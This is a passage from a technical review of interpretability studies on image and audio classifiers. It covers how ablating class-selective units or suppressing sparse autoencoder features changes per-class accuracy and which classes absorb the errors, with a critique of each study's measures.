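Researchers often average the two error rates for each pair of classes before they analyse a confusion matrix, which removes information that matters for interventions. Suppose a network labels 20 per cent of cats as dogs and 2 per cent of dogs as cats. The average is 11 per cent, the same as if both rates were 11 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is useful to someone who wants to change the network's label from "cat" to "dog", because it suggests that the network scores "cat" only slightly above "dog" on many cat pictures.

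Caglar and colleagues tested a related step, copying the errors in one direction over those in the other. From each confusion matrix, they estimated a curve relating the loss from a system's errors to the amount of information its answers carry about the pictures. Copying made the slope of this curve more uneven, typically by a factor of nearly four for ResNet-152 and about 1.7 for people. But these differences were significant only after they rescaled each curve to a common range, and they did not test averaging itself. Averaging loses the direction of errors as a matter of arithmetic, regardless of this experiment.

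One-way confusion can also arise without any change in the features that two classes share. Raising the constant $b_{dog}$ in the dog logit makes a network label more cats as dogs and fewer dogs as cats, but it doesn't change any activations or the cosines computed from them.

### Active units and used units

Two classes can activate similar units while later layers weight those units differently for each class. This is possible even for cat and dog, whose profiles have a cosine of 0.97. If we scale both profiles to length 1, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.97}$, or about 0.24, compared with about 0.75 for a cosine of 0.72, the average between vehicles and animals. Later layers can make up for the smaller distance with weights about three times as large along the direction in which the cat and dog profiles differ. Whether that is enough to separate cats from dogs depends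 on how much individual pictures vary around their class average, which cannot be determined from the profiles.

The reverse also happens. In the invented network with three units, the wheel unit is inactive on the dog picture but has the same weight, −0.3, for dog and for cat. Activation data from animals would never show this shared connection, but increasing the unit's activation lowers both logits equally.

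Averaging also hides information that the next layer receives. Each filter in Chouman and colleagues' network passes on 16 values, but the profile keeps only their mean. If a filter responded equally strongly to cats and dogs but in different parts of the picture, its mean would be the same for both classes, although later layers could still use the 16 values to tell them apart.

Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence that how active a neuron is differs from how much the model uses it. For each image, they set one neuron per layer to zero, choosing either the most active neuron or the one on the path with the highest attribution score. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last model in the table had first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

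| Model | Most active neurons removed | Path neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −26.50 |

In the first three models, removing the most active neurons made almost no difference. The comparison favours the path neurons, because Wang and colleagues used each picture's correct label to find them. They also removed only one neuron per layer, so other neurons may have compensated for the loss of the most active ones.

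The gap between attribution and activation was much smaller in another of their experiments. They kept only five neurons per layer for each class, set all the others in the part of the network they examined to zero, and tested the network on new pictures of that class. Accuracy was 54.1 per cent when they chose the five by attribution and 53.2 per cent when they chose them by activation. High activation was thus nearly as good as attribution for finding a set of neurons that could support a class, though it was a poor guide to which single neurons would harm the intact network's performance if removed.

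## Removing units: which classes lose accuracy and where the errors go

The first large ablation study measured performance over all classes together, which made class-selective units look unimportant. Later studies measured each class separately and found considerable drops in performance, but they mostly counted misclassified images without recording which class the network predicted instead.

### Single units and overall performance

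Morcos and colleagues studied three kinds of network: a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits; an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10; and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They ablated units one at a time by setting each to zero, and recorded how much the network's loss on test pictures rose. Loss is a measure of error that also takes the network's confidence into account. They then compared the rise in loss with the unit's selectivity index.

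Removing more selective units did not generally do more damage. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

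Part of the CIFAR-10 correlation may come from combining units from different layers. Later layers have more selective units, and removing units there does less damage, which is enough to produce a negative correlation across the whole network. When the correlation was calculated within each layer, early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and later layers showed none.

A larger problem is that overall accuracy averages over all classes. Suppose removing a dog unit lowers accuracy on dogs by 20 percentage points and doesn't affect other classes. Overall accuracy then falls by 2 points with ten classes and by 0.02 points with a thousand. If removing an edge detector lowered accuracy on every class by 3 points, the edge detector would look more important in both cases. Morcos and colleagues gave no results by class, so their experiment can't show which classes a selective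 unit supports or which classes the network predicted instead when it was removed.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the effect of removing class-selective channels depends on the layer. They removed growing numbers of channels from each of the four modules of ResNet-50 (successive groups of layers), either at random or starting with the most selective. Random removal reduced ImageNet accuracy more in the first three modules, while removing the most selective channels first reduced it more in the last. Morcos and colleagues had found no such relationship in later layers, possibly because they removed only one unit at a time. Ranadive and colleagues also measured accuracy over all classes, so their results don't show where the errors went either.

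### A unit for beds

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy separately for each class in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Their main example is a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

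These figures are consistent with each other. The test set had 200 pictures of each scene, so the network classified about 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms correctly. Those 76 pictures are 0.1 per cent of the 73,000 in the test set and account for roughly half of the overall drop in accuracy.

"Bed" is a better label for the unit than "bedroom", because removing the unit reduced accuracy on youth hostels even more than on bedrooms. If the unit only raised the bedroom score, removing it would make the network miss some bedrooms but could not reduce accuracy on youth hostels, since the youth hostel score would stay the same while a competing score fell. The unit must therefore also help the network recognise youth hostels. Beds are an obvious feature for the two scenes to share, and the pictures that activated the unit most strongly also showed beds.

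Other units followed the same pattern. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to signs on a white background lowered accuracy most on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Bottles and ambulances are different kinds of object, but both often carry lettering on a plain surface, and the losses followed that visual feature across categories.

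For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places network, removing that unit alone lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 class-level drops will be sizeable partly by chance, but the largest drops were smaller when Zhou and colleagues removed random directions in activation space instead of single units. The specialisation is therefore real, even if picking the worst-hit class exaggerates its size.

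Their results also explain the earlier findings. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal harmed the worst-hit class and the less it harmed overall accuracy. Of the properties they examined, only the sum of a unit's absolute weights was associated with greater overall damage. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) found a much stronger effect. Removing the neurons in the top tenth of the range of absolute weights reduced two ResNets to chance accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they did not recover after 20 more rounds of training. They did recover when the neurons in any other tenth were removed. Large weights thus help to find units that the whole network depends on, but a collapse to chance accuracy doesn't show which units serve a particular class.

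A unit's selectivity is only a moderate guide to which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each of 365 scenes. On units from networks it had not been trained on, it was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for random guessing. Selectivity is therefore informative, but naming units this way would still give the wrong class for most of them. Many of the mistakes may be near misses, such as bedroom instead of youth hostel, but Zhou and colleagues do not break them down.

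Batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off units at random during training, each reduced the class-level damage from removing single units. Results for single units in one network may therefore not carry over to a network trained differently.

### Classes that gained accuracy

Removing a unit can also correct some of the network's errors. For example, a living room with a large sofa might have activated the bed unit and been labeled "bedroom". Any gains in accuracy should therefore occur in scenes that the network had confused with bedrooms or hostels.

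Zhou and colleagues instead found slight gains in a few classes unrelated in meaning to the damaged ones, but left these gains out of their detailed results. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) attributes a similar observation, a gain for an unrelated class, to two other studies. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* also found that some ImageNet classes improved when the researchers removed 10 or 25 per cent of the filters in a layer of VGG-19, another convolutional network.

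Small gains may be due to chance, since with 200 pictures per scene, a gain of one percentage point is only two pictures. A class can also be unrelated in meaning and still look similar, as the bottles and ambulances show. Explaining why a class gained accuracy would require knowing which labels the classifier gave its pictures before the ablation.

Ranadive and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues as showing that gains in some classes can offset losses in others and leave overall accuracy unchanged. But the published numbers can be explained without such gains, since misclassifying another 76 of 73,000 pictures hardly changes overall accuracy.

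It is also unknown how the network classified the 30 bedroom pictures it no longer recognised, because Zhou and colleagues report only how many pictures of each class it still got right. If the unit supplies evidence of beds, removing it should make the network label bedrooms as rooms that seldom contain beds, such as living rooms. If the network mostly labelled them as hotel rooms, the unit would seem to have helped it distinguish bedrooms from similar rooms rather than detect beds.

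### Removing several units for one class

Removing a single unit can understate how much a class depends on a feature, because other units may carry the same feature. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed units from the same layer one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Removing random units had a negligible effect. They don't mention using separate images to choose the units and to measure the drop in accuracy, so the difference between chosen and random units may be somewhat overstated.

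Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by choosing units using training pictures and measuring the loss of accuracy on other pictures. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the 365 scenes. The four units in its last convolutional layer that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

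| Units removed (of 512) | Accuracy on "ski resort or not" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |

The middle column shows accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The network has 365 possible answers, so it probably mislabels few other scenes as ski resorts. If we ignore those errors, the scores correspond to recognising about 63 per cent of ski resorts before any units were removed, 28 per cent without the four units and 7 per cent without the twenty.

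Removing the units lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over 365 scene classes, which Bau and colleagues describe as hardly any effect. Summed over the classes, the drop is about 256 points, and ski resorts account for only about 56 of them. The other 200 or so could be spread across the remaining scenes at about half a point each, or ten snowy scenes could have lost 20 points each. In the second case, the units would serve snowy scenes in general, and the small average drop would be misleading evidence that they are specific to ski resorts.

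The two-way test also doesn't record which wrong class an image was assigned to, so a ski resort misclassified as a ski slope counts the same as one misclassified as a kitchen. Another of their findings does suggest that scenes share units. The units that best matched a recognisable concept tended to be important for many scenes, while units important for only one scene or none were harder to interpret.

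*Using pre-trained neural networks to validate the impact of distinct clusters* shows that some groups of units support recognition of a whole category. Suresh and Carter sorted AlexNet's neurons into clusters and looked for clusters whose removal harmed recognition of either living things or objects, but not both. Removing the best clusters reduced sensitivity for the intended category by 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a researcher removed a living-things cluster and tested the network only on dogs, accuracy would drop sharply, and the researcher could easily mistake the cluster for one specific to dogs. Suresh and Carter did not trace which animals the network mistook for which.

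### Selectivity combined with activity

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) asked whether the units that carry information about a class are also the ones the network needs to recognise it. They identified the informative units with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations of a group of units. If a probe can recognise juncos, which are small birds, from a group's activations, those units contain information about juncos.

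Researchers studied four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they measured a unit's selectivity as the difference between its average activation on that class and its average on other classes, and its magnitude as its overall activation. They split the units into four bands by selectivity and each band into four by magnitude, giving 16 groups of equal size. For each group, they trained a probe and, separately, set all of the group's units to zero.

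The two methods picked out different units. Probes did well with units that responded more to the class than to others, but also with units that responded less to it. Removing the second kind had no effect on recognition of the class. This makes sense, because a probe can identify pictures of juncos partly by a unit being inactive on them, but setting that unit to zero changes nothing when it is already inactive.

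Removing the group of units that was both the most selective and the most active did by far the most damage. Hayne and colleagues report that more selective units were more important mainly when they were also highly active. This pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 other groups mattered as well. The likely reason, based on the worked model, is that ablating a unit changes the margin between two classes only if the unit is active and has different weights for them.

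Their measure of selectivity also differs from the index that Morcos and colleagues used. If one unit has an average activation of 5.0 on a class and 3.0 on the others, and a second unit has 2.1 and 0.1, the difference is 2.0 for both, but the index is 0.25 for the first and 0.91 for the second. The first unit also responds strongly to other classes. The units that matter most for a class may therefore include many shared ones that the index ranks low.

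Hayne and colleagues measured damage by ranking all the classes by the probability the network gave them and counting how many places the correct class fell. For bookcases, removing the most selective and active group of units in one layer caused an average fall of nearly 300 places. For juncos, the fall did not exceed 60 places in any layer.

They did not record which classes overtook the correct one, but the size of its fall in rank gives some indication. Nearly 300 classes cannot all look like bookcases, so that ablation must have done broad damage. The fall for juncos could in principle be due to other birds alone, since ImageNet has about 60 bird classes. The average over many pictures can't confirm this, because a few very large falls could produce the same average.

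The rank of the correct class is a poor measure of confusion between similar classes. If the network ranks "bookcase" first for an image of a bookcase and an ablation moves "library" above it, the prediction becomes wrong but "bookcase" falls only one place. If "bookcase" instead falls from 200th to 500th, accuracy does not change, because the prediction was already wrong. An ablation that made the network label every bookcase as a library would therefore barely change the average rank of "bookcase", even though accuracy on that class would fall to zero.

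### Eight filters per class in CIFAR-10

Chouman and colleagues complemented their amplification experiment with an ablation. For each CIFAR-10 class, they chose eight filters by a primary-class rule, which allows only filters that are more selective for that class than for any other. They set these filters to zero and tested the network on pictures of that class that it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 to 61.7 per cent, a drop of 38.3 points, compared with 3.6 points for eight random filters.

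The paper gives the number of pictures as 100 per class in the text but 1,000 per class in the results table. The figure in the table can't be right, because the CIFAR-10 test set has only 1,000 pictures of each class and the network misclassified about 15 per cent of the whole set. The 1,000 is probably the total for the ten classes. An average over 1,000 pictures is fairly precise, but the result for a single class is less so because it is based on only 100.

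The gap between chosen and random filters grew with the number removed:

| Filters removed | Gap in accuracy loss (points) | Increase per additional filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 25.3 | about 7 |
| 8 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Chouman and colleagues conclude that a population of filters supports each class and that their rule ranks the filters by importance. The growth supports the first conclusion but fits the second less well, because the fourth and fifth filters added almost twice as much per filter as the first three. Redundancy could explain this, since the first removals may shrink the margin without changing many answers, so that the next removals change many more.

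The random filters provide an important control, because they rule out that removing any eight filters would do similar damage. They don't show that the chosen filters are specific to one class. Chouman and colleagues tested each set only on its own class and did not report what the network answered instead. The following invented results for 100 pictures of dogs would both produce a 38-point drop:

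| | Dog | Cat | Other animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After ablation, case A | 62 | 33 | 3 | 2 |
| After ablation, case B | 62 | 5 | 10 | 23 |

In case A, the filters mainly help the network tell dogs from cats, so it would be reasonable to call them "dog filters". Removing them may even improve the network's accuracy on cats. In case B, they probably detect something that many animals share, such as fur, so removing them should also reduce accuracy on cats, and the name "dog filters" would be misleading.

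Testing only correctly classified pictures also hides any gains, because accuracy starts at 100 per cent and cannot rise. The test excluded pictures of cats that the network had mistaken for dogs, so it cannot show whether removing the dog filters would have corrected those errors.

### The exception of deer

For deer, the gap between chosen and random filters was only 4.7 points, compared with an average of 38 points for the other nine classes. Chouman and colleagues point out that deer has the fewest selective filters of any class, and that selectivity for deer is spread more evenly among them.

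The even spread explains the result better than the smaller number of filters does. If no filter stands out, the top eight may contribute little more than the others, and the network may also recognise deer through filters that respond most strongly to another animal. On numbers alone, deer should have lost more accuracy, because eight filters are a third of the 24 selective for deer but at most 28 per cent of any other class's total.

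*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that removing randomly chosen units from a network, repeated 100 times, reduced accuracy much more for some classes than for others. The classes that lost the most and the least accuracy were equally well separated in the data, so separation did not explain the difference. One possible explanation in the paper is that the network represents the less affected class more redundantly.

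Deer may instead be the network's default answer, the class it outputs when there is little evidence for any other. Chouman and colleagues' amplification results fit this idea, since deer was among the easiest classes to produce and among the hardest to turn into another class. Redundancy could explain why deer was hard to turn into another class, but it doesn't obviously explain why deer was easy to produce.

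The two explanations predict different errors. If deer is the default, the network should label as "deer" many of the pictures from other classes that it misclassifies only after ablation. Setting all the filters in the last convolutional layer to zero would also test this, because the network would then give every picture the same label, which should be "deer" if deer is the default.

### Neurons shared by classical music and jazz

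The same difficulty arises with sound. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) examined a general-purpose audio network trained on unlabelled recordings. They found that classical music and jazz shared more neurons that were active mainly for a few classes than other pairs of genres did. They set the 26 shared neurons to zero and tested how well a simple classifier could still identify ten genres from the network's output.

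Before the ablation, the classifier identified every classical and jazz clip correctly. Afterward, accuracy improved for country and pop, whereas removing 26 random neurons had no effect. Kawamura and colleagues mention no loss for classical music or jazz. They suggest that the network had relied too heavily on the shared neurons and had misclassified some clips as a result. Lower scores for classical music and jazz could correct country and pop clips that had wrongly received those labels, but the researchers do not specify the wrong labels in their discussion. The gains may also amount to only a few clips, since the whole dataset has 100 per genre.

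Classical music and jazz apparently lost no accuracy, which is harder to interpret. Some damage might be expected, since the 26 neurons are a substantial part of the roughly 70 that the average genre has. But a classifier that gets every clip right may do so by a wide margin, and that margin could shrink without lowering accuracy.

A second experiment used acted emotional speech. Kawamura and colleagues removed 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness. Accuracy fell for both emotions and changed little for the others, as one would expect from shared neurons. Removing random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects.

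Kawamura and colleagues link the sharing of neurons between anger and happiness to arousal, because angry and happy speech are both energetic. If the neurons detect energy, removing them should leave the distinction between anger and happiness largely intact, and the misclassified recordings should mostly receive calmer labels, such as sadness. If angry recordings were labelled happy instead, the neurons would be helping to separate the two emotions. Kawamura and colleagues discuss only the changes in accuracy, which fit both possibilities.

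## Suppressing sparse features among closely related classes

Ablating a unit often reduces accuracy on several classes, possibly because the unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one visible thing, such as blue feathers or landing gear. This separation can't help when two classes share the visible thing itself, as cats and dogs share fur.

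### How to suppress one feature

An autoencoder encodes the activations *x* at one position in the picture as a list of feature activations *z*, then decodes *z* into a reconstruction of *x*:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in *z*, so most entries of *z* are zero. To suppress feature *j*, a researcher sets $z_j$ to zero, decodes, and feeds the result to the rest of the network. Because decoding is a weighted sum, this subtracts exactly $z_j d_j$ from the reconstruction, where $d_j$ is the feature's direction. If the rest of the network only averages over positions and computes logits, the margin of class *y* over class *c* changes by

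$$\Delta m = -\bar{z}_j\,(w_y - w_c)\cdot d_j$$

where $\bar{z}_j$ is the feature's average activation over all positions and $w_y$ and $w_c$ are the two classes' weights. As with a unit, suppression does nothing to the margin if the feature is inactive or if both classes weight its direction equally.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, and its errors alone can change predictions. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) passed CLIP's activations through an autoencoder without suppressing any features, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25 to 64.82 per cent. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) also reports that reconstruction alone usually makes CLIP less accurate. Someone who compared the original network with a reconstruction in which a feature was suppressed would wrongly attribute this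 loss to suppressing the feature.

One way to control for reconstruction error is to compare the edited reconstruction with one that keeps every feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) instead add the reconstruction error back after the edit, so the network receives its original activations minus the suppressed feature's contribution. The two methods give the same measured effect when the remaining layers are linear, but can differ otherwise.

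### Eight features in an aircraft classifier

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested suppression on a convolutional network that classifies aircraft into 70 families with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Many of the families look alike, so the network has to rely on fairly subtle differences.

The network's last convolutional stage outputs 768 channels at each position of a 7 by 7 grid. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on these activations, and its reconstructions captured 99.8 per cent of their variance. Sharma then inspected pictures and chose eight features that seemed to respond to recognisable parts of aircraft. Sharma tested each feature on the 50 patches in the test set that activated it most strongly.

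Sharma intervened in two ways. The first was to blur the 3 by 3 block of patches where the feature was most active. The second left the picture unchanged and set the feature to zero at all 49 positions, with the full reconstruction as the baseline. The margin here is the logit of the true family minus the highest logit of any other family.

| Intervention | Fall in true-class logit | Fall in margin | Predictions flipped |
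|---|---|---|---|
| blur the feature's region | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| blur a random region | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| suppress the feature | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| suppress a random feature | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

Milder versions of both interventions had very little effect. Blurring only the most active patch flipped 1.5 per cent of predictions, compared with 0.5 per cent for a random patch. Suppressing the feature only at that patch lowered the logit by 0.007. Such a small drop is unsurprising because the network averages over 49 positions before it classifies.

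Results for the separate features show that an important region need not mean an important feature:

| Feature mostly responds to | Most common family in its 50 patches | Flips after blurring | Fall in logit after suppression | Fall in margin after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fairings under the wing flaps | A330, 36% | 54% | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1, 78% | 38% | 0.081 | 0.033 |
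| windows of airliners | Boeing 737, 78% | 12% | 0.074 | 0.016 |
| windows of business jets | Gulfstream, 90% | 16% | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| struts between biplane wings | DH-82, 98% | 6% | 0.121 | 0.186 |
| rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 4% | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| landing gear strut and nearby parts | Dash 8, 100% | 24% | 0.151 | 0.160 |
| area around wing and engines | Boeing 747, 100% | 22% | 0.237 | 0.352 |

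Blurring the flap fairings changed more than half of the predictions, yet suppressing the fairing feature left the margin where it was.

If suppressing a feature lowers the true family's logit by more than it lowers the margin over the strongest rival family, the rival's logit must have fallen too. Suppressing the airliner-window feature lowered the true family's logit by 0.074 and its strongest rival's by 0.058. Most airliners have rows of windows, so the feature probably raises the logits of many airliner families.

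The same was true of the fairings and the cockpits, the other two features whose patches came from a mixture of families. For the five features with at least 90 per cent of their patches from one family, the rival's logit rose or barely changed. This is weak evidence, because there are only eight features and the effects are small, and Sharma does not analyse the figures this way. But one would expect this pattern if class-selective features separate families and less selective ones serve several families.

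### Why blurring did so much more than suppression

The blurred block covers up to 9 of the 49 positions, and blurring it changes every feature that depends on the lost detail, whereas suppression removes only one of 8,192 features. Sharma suggests that the network spreads its evidence over several features and places, which is the same redundancy as in the worked model. Even closely related classes can differ in several ways. A network could distinguish a Boeing 747 from other airliners by its upper deck, four engines and proportions, and if it lost one of these cues, it would still have the others.

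The autoencoder may add to the redundancy by splitting a single cue among several features. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) found that standard autoencoders often split visual concepts this way. A grass feature, for example, may be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other features are active instead. The researchers attribute this partly to the training objective, which treats neighbouring patches as independent. If this happened with the aircraft, other features would still have represented part of the landing gear after the "landing gear" feature was zeroed. The researchers' alternative autoencoder encourages neighbouring patches to share features, though it loses some fine detail. Repeating Sharma's experiment with it would show how much fragmentation matters.

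The patches where a feature activates most strongly also don't always show what it detects. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes this problem for features that are not tied to one place. Blurring the most active patch for such a feature may remove evidence that has little to do with the feature.

The absence of flips is weak evidence that suppression has no effect. Blurring lowered the margin by 4.9 on average and still left 78 per cent of predictions unchanged, so most of these pictures probably started with a large margin. Suppression lowered the margin by only 0.113, which could flip a prediction only if two families were almost tied, and such near-ties are unlikely in pictures that strongly activate a feature typical of their family. The fall in margin is more informative, and it shows a real but small effect.

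The blurring result has its own weaknesses. A random block may contain mostly sky, while a block chosen for its landing gear is always on the aircraft, so a fairer control would blur random parts of the aircraft. Several of the 50 patches also almost certainly came from the same picture. For the biplane feature, 49 of the 50 came from a single family, and the test set has only about 1,000 pictures, an average of 14 per family.

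Blurring changed 88 of 400 predictions, but Sharma did not record which family the network predicted instead, the most important omission for closely related classes. If the network relabelled Boeing 747s as other large airliners, the blurred regions held the details that separate similar families, whereas relabelling them as biplanes would mean a much broader loss of information.

### Birds that changed species

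In some pictures, suppressing one feature is enough to change the answer. Stevens and colleagues trained a simple classifier of 200 bird species on CLIP's output, with an accuracy of 79.9 per cent, and an autoencoder with 24,576 features on one of CLIP's inner layers. They show four examples:

| Suppressed feature | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|
| blue feathers | blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
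| yellow feathers | tropical kingbird | gray kingbird |
| black necklace | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| red feathers | purple finch | field sparrow |

Each new answer is a similar species that lacks the suppressed mark. The worked model predicts this within-category confusion when a distinguishing feature is removed. The examples also show which class gained, which the aircraft study did not.

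Stevens and colleagues chose their examples and give no success rate, so the examples do not show how often suppression works. Sharma's averages include every patch tested. The classes may also matter. A tropical kingbird differs from a gray kingbird mainly in its yellow chest, so one feature could account for most of the margin, whereas two aircraft families may differ in many small ways.

The same researchers also tested specificity on a network that labels every patch of a scene. Suppressing a feature for paintings removed a painting and hardly affected the rest of the room, which they take as evidence that features work independently. But paintings look nothing like walls, and when the researchers suppressed a feature that seemed to represent cars, a van in the same picture disappeared as well. The feature evidently represented at least two kinds of vehicle, which checking only the road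 and the buildings would not have revealed.

### Removing features in groups

If many features carry the evidence for a class, suppressing them together should have a larger effect than suppressing any one of them. Lim and colleagues found this in CLIP before the aircraft study. For each ImageNet class, they switched off the features most often active on its images, and accuracy fell sharply. Switching off random features made little difference until they removed a great many.

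In a second control, suppressing features that were often active across the whole dataset also had little effect, even though these features were very active. This is probably because they raise the logits of most classes together. By the same reasoning, many of the features most active on one breed of dog may support every breed. Lim and colleagues' accuracy figures do not show whether, after suppression, the network mistook the breed for another or no longer recognized a dog at all.

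Suppressing even a large group of features may leave much of the evidence intact. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a weak classifier of actions in videos. Zeroing the 50 features with the largest weights lowered its accuracy from 19.1 to 16.3 per cent, while zeroing 50 random ones left it at 19.2. The result also depended on how the autoencoder was trained. A version that encouraged features to persist from frame to frame concentrated the evidence in a handful of features, while other versions spread it out, so how redundant a network looks depends partly on the autoencoder.

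Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, removed connected groups. Their groups consist of ordinary units instead of sparse features. For a given picture, they start from a unit whose activation is in the top 1 per cent across all pictures, and link it to units in the next layer that meet two conditions:

- setting the first unit to zero lowers the second unit's activation by an unusually large amount;
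- the pictures that most activate the two units overlap more than average.

They repeat this from layer to layer until no links remain. Each resulting circuit is meant to represent one concept in the picture. A picture of a scoreboard yielded 17 circuits, including circuits for flags and for a clock.

Kwon and colleagues then set all units in the circuits to zero in four convolutional networks, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The average logit fell by 8.6, from 18.2 to 9.6. Removing the same number of random units lowered it by 2.35, and removing the same number from outside the circuits lowered it by less than 2. In three transformers, removing the circuits cut average accuracy from 73.6 to 39.7 per cent, while random removal cut it only to 72.8 per cent.

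These effects are far larger than Sharma's, although the networks, components and logit scales differ. Part of the gap between the effects of removing circuits and removing random units probably comes from activity alone, because each circuit starts from units that are unusually active on the test image, while many random units will be nearly inactive. Removing equally active units from outside the circuits would show how much the connections add to the effect.

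A fall in one class's logit also can't show that a circuit is specific to that class. Kwon and colleagues found a "wheel" circuit shared by tanks, minibuses and moving vans. Removing it could make the network worse at distinguishing minibuses from dogs but not from moving vans.

In another example, the network labelled a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit related to soccer balls raised the schipperke logit, as did doubling the activations in a circuit related to the dog. This is a useful way to trace an error, but the example covers only one image and two dissimilar classes. The researchers also acknowledge that one concept may be distributed over several circuits, so even a connected group can miss part of the concept.

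### Does the same feature exist in a second autoencoder?

Retraining an autoencoder from different random starting values produces different features, so a statement such as "this feature supports the Boeing 747" may describe one training run rather than the classifier. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into general-purpose representations. He trained five autoencoders in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each. He then matched every sampled feature to the feature with the most similar direction in each of the other autoencoders, with no two features sharing a match.

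Li ablated a feature and recorded the change in the network's output, δ. He then ablated its match and recorded that change, δ′. A pair passes if

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over the test pictures. A match that changes the output in the right direction but by half the right amount just passes.

| Network and layer | Features per autoencoder | Matched pairs that pass (of 2,560) | Features that pass in all four other autoencoders (of 640) |
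|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

Almost no pairs passed in the controls, which included autoencoders with random directions and shuffled matches, so chance does not explain the passes. Still, most features in the first two settings had no reliable counterpart. Similar directions did not guarantee a counterpart. Of the 512 closest matches at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 failed, since two features can have similar directions but be active on different parts of an image.

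Simple splitting, where the second autoencoder divides a feature among several as Mencattini and colleagues describe, explains few of the failures. Li tested this by fitting a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features to each feature from the first autoencoder. The number of passes rose only slightly, for example from 304 to 345.

Finer features seem to be harder to reproduce. While developing the test, Li also tried layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, and 41 per cent of pairs passed, compared with 70 per cent for half as many features. This is a problem for attempts to separate similar classes by dividing units more finely. But the rates may partly reflect limited training data. Li's autoencoders learned from 4,000 pictures, or about a million activations for DINOv2, whereas Stevens and colleagues used 100 million.

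Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li also tried a faster check that compares what two features add to the activations at the edited layer. It mispredicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, fewer than a rule based on directions alone. But one pair whose contributions agreed closely at that layer kept failing at the output, even on new pictures, so later layers can sometimes amplify a small difference.

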